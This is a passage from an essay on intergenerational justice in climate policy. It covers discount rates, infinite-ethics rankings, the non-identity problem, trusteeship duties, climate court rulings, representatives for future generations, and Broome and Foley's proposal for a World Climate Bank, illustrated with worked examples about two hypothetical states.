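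Arrow's 1% is also too small to solve the problem of excessive saving that led him to propose it. In Dasgupta's model, with a 4% return and an η of 1.5, a δ of 1% reduces the saving rate from 67% to 50%. Reducing it to 15% would require a δ of 3.1%, at which a person living a century from now would count for less than a twentieth of a person today.

Dasgupta doubts that this kind of partiality belongs in public decisions. A parent may favour their own child, but officials who favour their own generation seem to be letting personal interests affect their judgment.

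Mogensen defends partiality on the basis of family ties. Caring more about your spouse than about a stranger does not mean that the stranger has a lower moral status. Similarly, people might care most about their children, less about their grandchildren, and less again about more distant descendants, without thinking any of them inferior. But this justifies very little for a single country, because five-sixths of the benefits go to B, and someone in A has no closer tie to a stranger in B today than to one born in 100 years. Mogensen responds by treating everyone now alive as one community, whose descendants will include every future person. That may suit a global treaty, but it requires A's citizens to see B's descendants as their own.

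Even then, Mogensen does not think kinship removes the threat of large sacrifices. The weight on distant descendants should plausibly never fall below 1/500, whereas a δ of 1.5% would cut it to about 1/3,000,000 after a thousand years. At a weight of 1/500, 27 trillion future people still count for as much as 55 billion people today.

Parfit replies to the worry about sacrifice by proposing a direct limit on it. People who think no generation should have to give up more than a certain amount can still count everyone equally when choosing what to do within that limit. The $78 billion that A and B would spend is 1% of their combined income for a single year, which almost any limit would allow, yet a δ of 0.5% rules the project out. Someone would have to set the limit, and it is hard to justify choosing 5% of income, for example, over 10%. But arguing about the limit seems more honest than arguing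 about how much a person's life is worth in a given century.

### Ranking futures that never end

Arrow regarded a set of mathematical results as the strongest argument for a positive δ. Suppose only the present generation can invest, and each unit it gives up produces a small benefit for every later generation. If all generations count equally, the endless gains outweigh the finite loss, so however much the present generation invests, short of everything it has, investing more would be better.

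The economist Tjalling Koopmans studied how to rank endless sequences of generations by their wellbeing. He required the ranking to be sensitive, so that improving one generation's life without harming any other makes a sequence better. He also required it to be continuous, so that tiny changes in wellbeing do not cause sudden jumps in the ranking. Any ranking that meets both requirements has to favour earlier generations to some extent. Koopmans did not welcome this result, and said that ethically he preferred neutrality between generations.

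Counting people equally whenever they live creates a difficulty if generations go on forever. Suppose generations alternate between good lives and bad ones, starting with good. If a change gives the second generation good lives too, the new sequence should be better, because some people gain and nobody loses. But both sequences contain infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones, so one is a rearrangement of the other. If dates don't matter at all, the two should be equally good.

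Economists therefore usually require only that swapping the wellbeing of two generations makes no difference. Algaba, Moreno-Ternero and colleagues (2026), in *Intergenerational geometric transfers of income*, summarise Peter Diamond's classic 1965 result that no ranking can be impartial even in this weaker sense while also being sensitive, continuous and able to compare every pair of sequences. Basu and Mitra (2003), in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity*, proved that, without requiring continuity, no method of giving each sequence a numerical score can be both impartial and sensitive.

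Asheim (2010) argues in *Intergenerational Equity* that this work leaves people with a practical choice. They can keep both equal treatment and sensitivity and accept that no ranking they can write down will compare every pair of futures, or they can compromise on one of the two principles.

Leaving some pairs of futures unranked may matter very little. *Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics* describes a method that keeps a running total of wellbeing in each future and ranks one future above another if, after some date, its total is always higher. This method can't compare "good, bad, good, bad" with "bad, good, bad, good", because the totals are equal after every second generation. But it can rank A and B, because acting and waiting differ only now and in 100 years, so the gap between their totals stays fixed from then on.

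Asheim has also worked with Tapan Mitra and Bertil Tungodden on a principle that protects later generations when they are worse off. Under their principle, a sacrifice by a well-off present generation cannot make things worse if every later generation gains by the same amount and the present generation remains better off than they are. The principle still allows favouring the present when later people will be richer.

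None of these results supports a particular value of δ. Dasgupta notes that Koopmans's conditions are consistent with extremely low values, and that humanity will not last for ever. With a finite number of generations, adding up everyone's wellbeing is both impartial and sensitive. The sacrifices can still be large when there are many generations, but the results about endless sequences add little to that worry.

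### Whom does delay harm?

Suppose A and B wait, and a century later people suffer $600 billion of damage. Parfit's non-identity problem, which already complicated claims about past emissions, also complicates the seemingly obvious claim that the delay harmed these people. Each person grew from a particular egg and sperm, and if their parents had conceived a month later, a different person would have been born. If A and B had acted, most or all of the people who suffer the damage might never have been born. As long as their lives are worth living, the delay did not leave them worse off.

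Parfit responded that an outcome can be worse without being worse for any particular person. In one of Parfit's examples, a health service has to cancel one of two programmes. One treats pregnant women, so that a thousand children avoid a disability they would otherwise have had. The other advises women to delay conceiving, so that a thousand children without the disability are born instead of a thousand different children with it. Only the first programme makes particular children better off, but Parfit thought the two equally worthwhile, and many people agree. On this view, the damage counts against waiting equally, whoever suffers it. The table for A and B needs no changes, because it records what happens to the people alive at a given date, regardless of their identity.

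Counting people equally whenever they live gets harder when a policy changes how many people will live. If the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing, a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, thriving one. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Longtermism faces the same difficulty because, on Greaves and MacAskill's reasoning, most of the loss from extinction is the good lives that would never begin. People who think that nobody is wronged by not being born will see a much smaller loss.

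Other philosophers keep the idea of harm but redefine it. They argue that someone can harm people by leaving them without enough food, water or security, even if those people would not otherwise have existed. This definition covers the worst damage in B but gives little reason to prevent losses to A's descendants, who will have incomes of about $266,000 if growth continues and could lose $100 billion between them and still have enough of all three.

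David Boonin instead defends the ordinary definition of harm and accepts that, in these cases, nobody is harmed. Mogensen uses this against Parfit's own objection to kinship discounting. Parfit held that family ties never excuse inflicting grave harm, so kinship could not justify discounting a policy's worst effects. But if distant people would not exist without the policy, it is unclear that the policy harms them. This weakens the objection, though it gives no positive reason to care less about their suffering.

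A duty of trusteeship owed to whoever comes next would also avoid the problem, because it would not depend on knowing who they will be.

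## The view that each generation holds the world in trust

In law, a trustee looks after property for someone else. Trustees may be allowed to use the property, but they must not run it down, and they owe this duty even to beneficiaries who do not exist yet, such as a family's future grandchildren. A trustee could not justify letting the family house collapse by showing that repairs earned less than 2% a year. Many lawyers and some philosophers think everyone now alive has the same duty to later people. If they are right, A and B owe later people a minimum inheritance, even if its present value is low.

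The legal scholar Edith Brown Weiss gave the idea its best-known form in *In Fairness to Future Generations* (1989). Wewerinke-Singh and Mead's *Intergenerational Equity* (2025), a handbook chapter on climate litigation, sets out the three duties that Brown Weiss thought each generation has:

- **Conserve options.** Later people should inherit enough resources to satisfy their own values, whatever those turn out to be. Wiping out a wild relative of wheat would breach this duty even if nobody wants the plant today.
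- **Conserve quality.** The environment should be in comparable condition, on balance, from one generation to the next. The words "on balance" let a generation offset a dirtier river with cleaner air.
- **Conserve access.** No generation should have a privileged claim to the Earth and its resources.

Officials can apply these duties without guessing how much a dollar will matter to people in 2126, but the duties are much less precise than a present value. For A and B, the answer depends on what the $600 billion of damage consists of. Waiting may not breach any of the three duties if the damage is to roads and houses that people can rebuild, but if it includes fish stocks that never recover, waiting permanently removes an option.

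### Just savings

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing their own place in it, or even which generation they belonged to. But they know that they all live at the same time, and nothing they decide can change what earlier generations left them. A selfish group could therefore agree to save nothing for later generations without losing anything. Rawls at first assumed that they would care about their children and grandchildren. He later replaced this assumption with a requirement that they choose the saving rule they would want every earlier generation to have followed.

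Under the resulting rule, the just savings principle, poor generations save a little and richer ones save more, until society can support institutions that protect everyone's basic liberties. After that, people need only maintain what they have. The principle would rule out the 97.5% saving rate in Dasgupta's model, since anyone might turn out to belong to an early, poor generation.

The damage to A looks bearable by this standard. The $100 billion loss is $1,000 each for 100 million people, which is unlikely to threaten anybody's liberties. In B, with today's population, the loss is about $1,670 each. That is 6% of one year's income if incomes there grow by 1.5% a year for a century, but 28% if they don't grow at all, which is enough to set back a country that is still building its schools and courts.

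Rawls meant the principle to apply to a society's own descendants. For other societies he proposed, in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), a duty of assistance. This duty also has a target, and it ends once a society can support decent institutions of its own. Under it, A would probably owe later people in B some help with damage that threatened those institutions, but not with every loss.

### Can a fund replace a wetland?

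Trustees often change what a trust contains, for instance by selling land to buy shares. Economists and ecologists disagree about whether a generation may do the same with nature.

Under weak sustainability, a generation has done its duty if the combined value of the machines, skills and natural resources it passes on does not fall. The economist John Hartwick showed in 1977 that a country could use up an exhaustible resource and still keep its consumption constant forever if it invested all the profits from the resource in machines and other capital. His proof assumes that capital can keep replacing the resource as it dwindles.

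Strong sustainability rejects that assumption for at least some parts of nature. On this view, a generation has to pass on a stable climate or a living fishery itself, however much money it also leaves.

Suppose A and B wait, but invest the $78 billion at 3% a year, which grows to $1,500 billion for their descendants after a century. Suppose also that a fifth of the damage is the permanent loss of wetlands in B. The plan passes the weak test because the fund is worth more than the damage, even at Freeman and Groom's rising prices for nature. It would fail that test only if the wetlands were worth more than $1,000 billion. The plan fails the strong test whatever the wetlands are worth, because later generations will not have them.

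A country meets the weak test only if the fund survives. Nauru, a Pacific island state, mined most of its interior for phosphate in the twentieth century and put part of the income into trust funds for its people. By the early 2000s, bad investments and overspending had consumed most of the money, and the mined land is still largely unusable. A poor country that swaps nature for money can lose both, so its risk is greater than the arithmetic shows.

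The strong test has the opposite weakness. If no generation may use up any copper or oil, then nobody can ever use them. Its defenders therefore usually limit it to things that people cannot live without or replace, such as the ozone layer. The most defensible position seems to be to preserve a short list of irreplaceable things and compensate later generations with money for the loss of anything else. However, the living still have to write the list, and they can leave off whatever is expensive to preserve.

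### Promises in treaties

As early as 1972, governments recognised in the Stockholm Declaration a "solemn responsibility" to protect the environment for present and future generations. Article 3 of the 1992 climate convention asks countries to protect the climate both for people alive now and for those who come later, and to share the work equitably, in line with their common but differentiated responsibilities. That sentence covers both fairness among states and fairness across generations, but gives no guidance on what to do when they conflict.

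The 1997 treaty on nuclear waste, known as the Joint Convention, is more specific, with one clause about harm and another about burdens. Under the first, countries must strive to avoid predictable effects on future generations greater than those they permit for people now. If a regulator lets a waste store expose its neighbours to 0.3 millisieverts of radiation a year, the store's designers should try to ensure that nobody living 500 years from now is exposed to more than that. The limit is the same at every date, much as in the waste rules that Arrow cited.

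Countries must also aim to avoid imposing "undue burdens" on later generations, a duty that is harder to apply. Storing waste above ground is cheap today, but people would have to guard and rebuild the store for thousands of years. Sealing the waste deep underground avoids that work but makes it hard to recover if later generations find a safer treatment or a use for it. Sparing them a burden can therefore take away an option, which would breach Brown Weiss's first duty. French law addresses this by requiring the country's planned underground store to stay reversible for at least a century.

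In September 2024 world leaders adopted the UN Declaration on Future Generations, which defines future generations as all those that do not yet exist and will inherit the planet. It commits governments to take the long term into account in their planning, but it is not legally binding. Governments only took note of the Secretary-General's proposal to appoint a special envoy to represent future generations.

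### How judges look for burdens pushed onto later people

The Supreme Court of the Philippines was one of the first courts to rely on a duty to later generations. In 1993 it sided with a group of children who wanted the government to cancel every timber licence in the country after decades of heavy logging. The judges reasoned that the children, by claiming their own right to a sound environment, were also performing their duty to protect it for later generations.

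Judges in climate cases have had to decide when a weak policy puts an unfair burden on people in the future. Suppose State A emits 400 million tonnes a year and can safely emit 4 billion tonnes more in total.

| State A's plan | Emitted in the first ten years | Left after that |
|---|---|---|
| Steady cuts to zero over 20 years | 3.0 billion tonnes | 1.0 billion tonnes |
| Slow cuts, to 320 million tonnes a year by year 10 | 3.6 billion tonnes | 0.4 billion tonnes |

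Under the slow plan, people in year 10 would have to cut emissions from 320 million tonnes to zero within two and a half years. They would face sudden limits on travel, heating and work that the steady plan would have avoided.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found much the same pattern in a 2019 law that required a 55% cut in emissions by 2030 and aimed for climate neutrality by 2050, but set yearly limits only up to 2030. An expert council had estimated that Germany could emit another 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020, and the emissions permitted up to 2030 would have left less than 1 billion of that. According to Wewerinke-Singh and Mead, the Court held that rights protect people against the state "unilaterally" offloading such burdens onto the future. According to its press release, *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful*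 (2021), the law was incompatible with fundamental rights only insofar as it lacked sufficient rules for cuts from 2031 onwards. The Court did not strike down the 2030 target, but within months parliament raised it to 65% and brought the neutrality target forward to 2045.

The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021) protects the rights of people already alive, including young complainants who would themselves have to live under sudden emissions cuts. It also recognises a duty to protect future generations, but calls this duty "objective", meaning that the state has it although no unborn person holds a matching right.

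Dutch courts made a similar distinction in the Urgenda case, in which an environmental group sued the state for faster cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. The district court ruled in 2015 that the state's duty of care covered future generations, who should not bear a disproportionate share of the consequences of climate change. The higher courts upheld the result but did not decide that point, because the danger to living people was enough to support the ruling.

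Relying on living people works well for burdens that arrive in the 2030s. It does little for people who will live with rising seas in 2200, or for those who would suffer the damage in A and B, because hardly anyone alive today will be living in a century.

In the European Court of Human Rights' *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the complainants were older Swiss women. The judges held that the individual women did not qualify as victims but that their association could sue. One reason for allowing this was that future generations cannot take part in today's decisions, although they will bear increasingly severe effects. They found that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life. A summary by the Geneva Centre for Human Rights Advancement and Global Dialogue (2024) lists what the Court expects of a government:

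- a date for carbon neutrality and a total for the emissions that remain until then;
- intermediate targets for cutting emissions;
- evidence of whether it is meeting those targets;
- regular updates to the targets;
- timely and consistent action.

Bähr (2025), the association's lawyer, adds that the Court wanted binding measures that avoid a disproportionate burden on future generations. The University of Auckland's *What does the European Court of Human Rights' KlimaSeniorinnen judgment mean* traces this reasoning about burdens to the German ruling. A's slow plan would fail on several of these points unless its government at least published the total and later targets.

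Enforcement has been slower. International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)* reports that the committee of European governments that supervises such judgments found Switzerland's response still insufficient and asked for another report in 2026.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went furthest, in an advisory opinion of July 2025. According to the legal scholar Peter Lawrence, it held that a climate strategy must not impose disproportionate burdens on future generations, and concluded that states must take immediate and intermediate measures on the way to carbon neutrality. It also held that climate action should not overburden people living now. The Court saw an "emerging trend" towards recognising future generations as holders of rights, but left unclear whether anyone could bring a claim on their behalf.

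Some judges examine the numbers less closely. In 2015 a court in the US state of Washington accepted that the state held the air in trust for future generations, but found that the government had met its duty just by starting to write climate regulations.

### The International Court of Justice

The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what states owe to "present and future generations" in relation to climate change. In its July 2025 answer, the court called the relevance of intergenerational equity "undisputable" and described present generations as "trustees of humanity", who must preserve dignified living conditions and pass them on.

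Intergenerational equity has limited legal effect. The Court treats it as a guide to interpreting existing rules, alongside equity in general, sustainable development, the precautionary principle and common but differentiated responsibilities. The guide cannot override those rules. If a treaty clause has two plausible readings, judges should lean towards the one that is fairer to later generations, but intergenerational equity does not forbid what a clause plainly permits.

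The Court also said that whenever states plan, decide on and carry out climate policy, their considerations must include "due regard" for the interests of future generations and for the long-term effects of their actions. Unlike the Inter-American Court, it did not ask whether the resulting burden would be disproportionate. It also did not say whether states owe their duties to future people themselves. Its vice-president, Julia Sebutinde, argued in a separate opinion that they do, but Lawrence finds that she did not explain the basis for this view.

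On 20 May 2026 the General Assembly voted 141 to 8, with 28 abstentions, to welcome the opinion. The United Nations' *General Assembly Strengthens Fight against Climate Change* lists the eight opponents as Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen. The United States objected that the resolution treated a non-binding opinion as binding and would interfere with states' control of their own energy policy. Saudi Arabia wanted climate obligations confined to the climate treaties. The Assembly rejected every amendment that opponents proposed.

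The large majority shows broad support for the opinion as a whole, but it is weak evidence of agreement about future generations. The UN General Assembly's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2026) mentions future generations and intergenerational equity only in its preamble, not in the numbered paragraphs, which call on states to act. The closest those paragraphs come is a call to let children and young people participate in climate decisions.

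The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights has not yet given its view. The Pan African Lawyers Union and dozens of other organisations and lawyers asked it for an advisory opinion in May 2025. As of mid-November 2026, the court had received about 117 submissions and expected to answer in 2027, allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026) reports. The request lists future generations as a vulnerable group, so the judges will have reason to discuss them directly.

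### Could "due regard" become a formality?

Lawrence worries that a government could satisfy the International Court with a box-ticking exercise. A's ministers could add a paragraph to the slow plan saying they had considered future generations, and change nothing else. In *Implications of the ICJ's Advisory Opinion on State Obligations around Climate Change* (Lalonde, 2026), a jurist who helped prepare a petition to the Court complains that due regard "entails only minimal implementation". Lalonde thinks the judges could have used Brown Weiss's duties, or the Maastricht Principles of 2023, in which legal experts argued that future people have human rights too.

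The law of the sea also requires states to have due regard for one another's rights, and the phrase has had some force there. In 2015 an arbitration tribunal ruled that Britain had breached this duty when it declared a marine reserve around the Chagos Islands, where Mauritius has rights. The tribunal thought that due regard would usually involve at least some consultation, and it found Britain's inadequate. A judge could ask similar questions about A's slow plan, such as what alternatives ministers looked at and why they rejected them. But future people, unlike Mauritius, cannot complain about how they are treated.

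Defenders of the Court can also reply that strict duties on today's states help later people without mentioning them. The Court held, for example, that each state's climate pledge must represent its highest possible ambition. Lawrence accepts this up to a point, but argues that without short-term and intermediate targets, governments can still shift the burden to later generations. The European and German tests are stronger because they require a government to publish figures that others can check. A state would find it much harder to fake due regard if it had to publish a table like the one for A, showing how much it may emit in each decade.

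The judges may have held back because some developing countries suspect that protecting future people favours rich countries. They may also have doubted that courts should strike this balance, since elected governments normally do this. The European judges' point about exclusion is a fairly good answer to that doubt, because elections cannot correct a bias against people who have no vote.

### Who could speak for people not yet born?

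Another remedy is to give future people a representative when decisions are made, as Malta proposed to the UN in 1992. Its delegation pointed out that future generations are "downstream" of decisions, have no voice in them and cannot bargain. It added that courts already appoint guardians for children, who also cannot protect their own interests. Malta wanted a UN guardian with the right to argue for future generations before any institution whose decisions could seriously affect them.

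Lawrence suggests that judges accept written arguments from organisations acting for future generations, a change they could make themselves. This would take few resources, and it might have prompted more of the International Court's judges to answer the question the Assembly asked. He and Michael Reder develop the case for representation in *Representing Future Generations* (2026).

*Global Climate Governance, Short-Termism, and the Vulnerability of Future Generations* (Caney, 2022) compares ten proposals for international bodies. They include a UN high commissioner for future generations, a less powerful special envoy, a commission of several people, and a new role for the Trusteeship Council, a UN body that supervised former colonies until it became inactive in 1994. Caney asks whether each proposal would make a difference, whether it is democratically legitimate, how it would affect justice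 and liberty among people alive now, and whether governments would agree to it.

These standards conflict. A guardian who can only give advice will help governments that already want to plan ahead, but is unlikely to stop a country determined to sell its coal. Governments would resist creating a guardian with the power to stop such a country. Caney compares this to Barrett's argument that treaties which demand more attract fewer members.

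Experience in Israel and Wales supports the comparison. Israel's parliament appointed a commissioner for future generations in 2001 who could demand information about bills and time to comment on them. Some members came to resent the interference, and parliament did not renew the post after the first term ended in 2006. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who mostly advises and reviews public bodies and cannot overrule them.

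Representatives also need a reason to care about people who can neither reward nor dismiss them. Caney doubts that the young are the obvious choice for the role, because some older people in poor countries are more vulnerable to climate change than young people in rich ones. A study of the British youth delegation to the climate talks found that many of its members emphasised people who were already vulnerable rather than future generations.

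The most ambitious of Caney's proposals is a global assembly of citizens picked at random, who don't need to win elections or please donors. In one version, climate negotiators would have to defend their draft agreement in public before the assembly. In 2021 a small version, made up of 100 people chosen from around the world, issued a declaration at the start of that year's UN climate conference in Glasgow. Caney thinks it is too early to tell whether such assemblies change what governments do. He also notes that much of the conflict over climate policy takes place inside states, where a global assembly has little influence.

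Even a perfectly motivated representative would have to guess what later people want. Someone speaking for B's people in 100 years might press for wetlands when they would prefer a fund worth $1,500 billion, or the reverse. The representative could tell A and B about the $600 billion of damage, but could offer them nothing in return for preventing it.

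## The view that later generations can repay present ones for acting

People living in 2126 cannot send money back to A and B, but A and B already leave them a great deal, including roads, factories, farmland and knowledge. A and B could pay for the project by leaving less. People now would consume as much as before, and later people would inherit less but avoid the damage. If the damage avoided is large enough, later people would be better off and nobody would be worse off. Broome (2012), in *The Public and Private Morality of Climate Change*, proposes this approach, known as efficiency without sacrifice, because national leaders have repeatedly refused to impose the cost of cutting emissions on their own voters.

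Broome and Foley (2016), in *A World Climate Bank*, explain the idea with two islands. Factories on Windward Island blow smog over Leeward Island, and the wind is too strong for Leeward to send anything back. If Windward regularly floats gifts downwind, it can cut its smog a little without making a sacrifice, by keeping some of the gifts. Both islands gain, because Windward has never had to pay for its smog and so produces it until the last unit is worth almost nothing to it.

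The method also works if people do not deliberately leave anything to their heirs, because generations overlap. Workers today could pay the old larger pensions to compensate them for cutting emissions, then collect larger pensions themselves from workers not yet born.

### When everyone can gain

Everyone can gain only if prevention returns more than the investment it displaces. The project in A and B, which returns 2.06% a year, meets this condition if the money would otherwise have earned 2%. Later people would inherit $565 billion less but avoid $600 billion of damage, leaving them $35 billion better off. At 3%, they would be $899 billion worse off. Checking this condition requires no view about how much later people matter, unlike choosing a discount rate.

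Compensating present people uses up most of the project's benefit to later people. If present people paid the $78 billion by consuming less, later people would gain the full $600 billion instead of $35 billion. Broome calls the outcome with this sacrifice "Optimum" and the one without it "Compensation". Broome agrees with Stern and Nordhaus that the best policy involves some sacrifice by the present, and defends Compensation only because the talks aimed at Optimum keep failing.

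Broome and Foley argue that economic theory guarantees some bargain of this kind, because greenhouse gas emissions are an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who cause it. Lawlor (2016), in *The Absurdity of Economists' Sacrifice-free Solutions to Climate Change*, objects that theory cannot establish this without evidence. Foley's original model includes only consumption now, consumption later, ordinary capital and a cleaner atmosphere, and leaves out whether other energy sources can replace fossil fuels. Lawlor seems right about large changes. The theory makes a good case that the first small cut in emissions pays for itself, since it costs emitters almost nothing, but a $78 billion project may or may not pay for itself.

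The test also treats later people as one group. Who gains among them depends on which state cuts its investment.

| How the states divide the $78 billion | A's people in 100 years | B's people in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| A $11.4 billion, B $66.6 billion (Nash's bargain) | $17 billion better off | $18 billion better off |
| A $60 billion, B $18 billion (equal shares of income) | $335 billion worse off | $370 billion better off |

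In the first row, nobody in either state loses, now or later. This answers an objection to the bargaining view, which is that the people who pay are not the people who benefit. In the second row, everyone can still gain, but only if people in B pay people in A between $335 billion and $370 billion a century from now.

Both rows use the same rate of return for investments in the two states. Poor countries are short of capital, so investments in B probably earn more. If they earn 3%, B's $66.6 billion would have grown to $1,280 billion, and B's descendants would lose heavily by giving it up. B would do better to borrow the money from savers in A at 2%.

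### A bank that lends for centuries

Broome and Foley propose that a climate bank raise the money by selling bonds. Investors who buy the bonds have less to put into ordinary projects, so interest rates rise until the least profitable projects are no longer worth funding. The bank lends the proceeds to fund wind farms and insulation and to compensate people for higher energy prices.

Broome and Foley point out that governments always borrow from people alive at the time, even if politicians describe this as borrowing from the future, and that later taxpayers will repay later bondholders. The cost to later people is therefore the lost investment, which can exceed the interest on the debt. If A and B borrow at 2% but their bonds displace projects that would have earned 3%, later people lose $1,499 billion of capital, even though the bond repayments come to $565 billion.

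The compensation would cover almost everyone who loses. A government that taxes carbon can return the revenue by cutting income tax, but Broome and Foley expect this to fall short, so their plan needs loans. They also propose paying owners of coal, oil and gas to leave it in the ground. The payment would reflect the reserves' real value, which is below their market price because that price includes fuel that nobody can burn without wrecking the economy on which demand for it depends.

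Climate change unfolds over 200 to 400 years, while bond markets treat about fifty years as long-term. Few governments could borrow for 300 years on reasonable terms, so Broome and Foley propose a World Climate Bank, owned by its member governments as the World Bank is. It would have three supports:

- **Income.** The bank would have first claim on carbon taxes or permit sales, and on a share of other national revenue as those shrink.
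- **Membership.** A country would have to belong to the bank in order to belong to the World Trade Organization, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) or the World Bank, which would make leaving expensive.
- **Demand.** Central banks could hold the bonds as reserves, much as they hold US Treasury bills.

The membership rule is a strong form of the issue-linking that some economists propose for climate treaties. It needs the agreement of governments that have resisted much weaker commitments. Broome and Foley restated the proposal in a new version of *A World Climate Bank* (2022), and Broome was still arguing for it in 2024.

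### Models in which every region and generation gains

Kotlikoff and colleagues have tried to calculate how large the gains could be and who would have to pay whom. Their model has 18 regions, each with 80 generations alive at once, and its people care only about their own consumption. In the model, warming lowers output in hot regions and raises it in very cold ones, so Canada and Russia gain from climate change if nobody acts.

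Under the policy, every region taxes each tonne of carbon dioxide at the present value of the damage it will do worldwide. An institution such as the IMF also pays or charges each generation in each region so that all of them gain by the same percentage. It borrows to make the early payments and taxes later generations to service the debt. To find the gain, the researchers guess a percentage, work out the payments and charges it requires, and adjust the guess until the payments and charges balance in present value.

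They ran the model with four assumptions about how much damage warming does. The table shows gains as the equivalent percentage rise in a person's consumption.

| Peak loss of world output if nobody acts | Carbon tax without transfers | Equal gain for everyone | Highest net tax on any generation | Minimum gain if net taxes stop at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4% | −9.1% to +8.0% | 0.6% | 6.7% | 0.6% |
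| 7.9% | −12.1% to +16.9% | 1.4% | 14.6% | 1.4% |
| 13.0% | −15.5% to +34.0% | 3.0% | 28.8% | 2.8% |
| 16.7% | −18.0% to +47.6% | 4.3% | 39.9% | 4.0% |

(The net taxes are shares of lifetime consumption.)

Kotlikoff and colleagues emphasise the last row, partly because their model leaves out sudden climate shocks. In that case the tax starts at $87.50 a tonne and rises by 1.4% a year, and peak warming falls from 3.7°C to 2.1°C. The largest payments, around 15% of lifetime consumption, go to people alive now or born soon in Russia, Eastern Europe and former Soviet Central Asia, where industries use a lot of fossil fuel. Indians born after 2200 pay the most, about 40%. People born in the long run in sub-Saharan Africa and Brazil pay about 30%, and those in the United States and China almost 15%.

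Limiting the tax on any generation to 10% lowers the guaranteed gain only from 4.3% to 4.0%, and some later Indians gain 35.6%. The likely reason is compound interest. At 4% a year, $1,000 that the institution collects 180 years from now supports less than $1 of borrowing today, so heavy taxes on people that far in the future hardly help people now. This is probably the paper's most useful result, because the limit removes the heaviest taxes while barely reducing the guaranteed gain.

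The gains depend on nearly all regions joining soon. If all regions wait 20 years, the 4.3% gain falls to 2.8%. If every region except China takes part, the others gain about 60% less.

Compensating early generations also reduces the measured benefit in other models. In the simulation by Kübler and colleagues, the overall gain fell from 1.6% to 0.42% when transfers kept early generations about as well off as they would have been without the policy, although the last generation still gained nearly 1.4%. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) reports that further refinement raises the overall gain only to about 0.45%.

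### Would later governments pay?

A future Indian government could enjoy the cooler climate and refuse to pay for it. Kotlikoff and colleagues accept that by 2120 young Indians would have no incentive to keep the bargain, and they consider the version with 40% taxes extremely unlikely to succeed. Their 10% limit on taxes makes refusal less tempting.

The problem is smaller within a single country. If A's people fund prevention by building fewer factories, their descendants repay them by inheriting fewer factories, and no later government can undo that. When B's taxpayers owe money to A's savers, repayment depends on a promise that B's government can break. If it defaults after 80 years, the loss falls on the people who hold the bonds at that time, and those who received the compensation are already dead.

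Investors lend against promises that no court can enforce. CEPR's *Build now, pay later* cites bonds that fund vaccines and are repaid from donors' later aid, and the European Union's pandemic recovery bonds. Rating agencies gave their top grade to large amounts of the EU bonds. These cases support borrowing by rich governments over a few decades, but they are much weaker support for asking poorer countries to pay over two centuries.

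### Paying people to stop harming you

Broome admits that Compensation is unjust. If someone unjustly hurts you every day, you may be better off paying them to stop, but the injustice remains. Broome and Foley add that emitters have no right to the money. Maltais (2015) observes in *Making Our Children Pay for Mitigation* that the present generation can set such terms only because it dominates people not yet born.

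Kotlikoff and colleagues answer that Indians gain as much as people in the richest regions, but the gains are equal only as a percentage of consumption. A gain of 4.3% is worth $2,580 a year to someone who consumes $60,000 and $258 to someone who consumes $6,000.

Some philosophers think repayment is fair in any case, because later people will probably be richer and will receive most of the benefit. This is a reasonable argument for charging A's descendants, but a much weaker one for charging B's, who would still be poorer after a century of steady growth than A's people are now.

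Broome and Foley want most of the gains to go to poor people and to those who have emitted little, but A and B have little gain to distribute. Even if B received the entire gain, A would contribute $13.8 billion and B would still pay 82% of the cost.

### What the money leaves out

A bargain measures harm by what its victims would pay to avoid it. Kelleher (2015), in *Is There a Sacrifice-Free Solution to Climate Change?*, gives the example of two office workers. Tyler smokes five cigarettes a day, and Brittany pays him to smoke fewer. After he has given up three, he wants $7 to give up the next, but she will pay only $5, so he keeps smoking two. The bargaining ends there, however much those two cigarettes harm her lungs. Broome also doubts that money can measure a loss such as damage to the Earth's beauty. A bank that stopped cutting emissions where the bargaining ended would therefore probably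 stop too early.

Compensation may also fail the people it is meant to protect. Lawlor notes that people usually demand more to give something up than they would have paid to get it. Someone who bought a house for £350,000 would probably want more than that to let the council demolish it. Cutting investment can also hurt the people compensation is meant to protect, because few investments benefit only those not yet born. Delaying road repairs by two or three years more than doubles the cost, and analysts of large public projects treat 20 or 30 years as a fairly long horizon. The example of A and B leaves this out by assuming that the $78 billion and all its returns would have stayed invested for a century.

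The non-identity problem complicates this bargain too. The people who would exist if A and B waited would pay nothing for a policy under which they would never be born. Because different people would exist under each policy, economists cannot describe either policy as better for some and worse for none. Kelleher replies that a policy does not make people worse off by leaving them unborn, so acting and taking compensation still harms nobody. Broome (2024), in *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024*, describes a new definition of efficiency that also avoids the problem, but concedes that the definition makes the result less significant in practice.

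In their 2022 version, Broome and Foley require that existing people lose nothing and that the resources left to later people are at least as good as before. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, responding in *A World Climate Bank*, asks what "as good" means. If there were twice as many later people and total resources stayed the same, each person would have half as much. Choosing between total and per-person resources requires a moral argument, which the proposal was meant to avoid.

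### An unfair improvement or none

Broome and Foley reply to most of these objections that the alternative is continued failure. They think insisting on the best outcome gets in the way of a good one, and that the world should tackle unfair distribution separately. Kelleher and Maltais both agree that acting with compensation would be much better than carrying on as now.

Broome also hopes that later governments could cancel the debt and so move from Compensation towards Optimum. That seems to work only if they cancel it early, while people who received compensation still hold the bonds. After that, cancelling moves money from later bondholders to later taxpayers, and it cannot make up for investment, such as in factories, that was never made.

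Arrhenius doubts that reform needs everyone's consent. Universal suffrage was introduced even though some people had an interest in opposing it. National governments could buy out fossil fuel companies themselves. They could also lower the price by threatening to nationalise the companies, which a bank cannot do.

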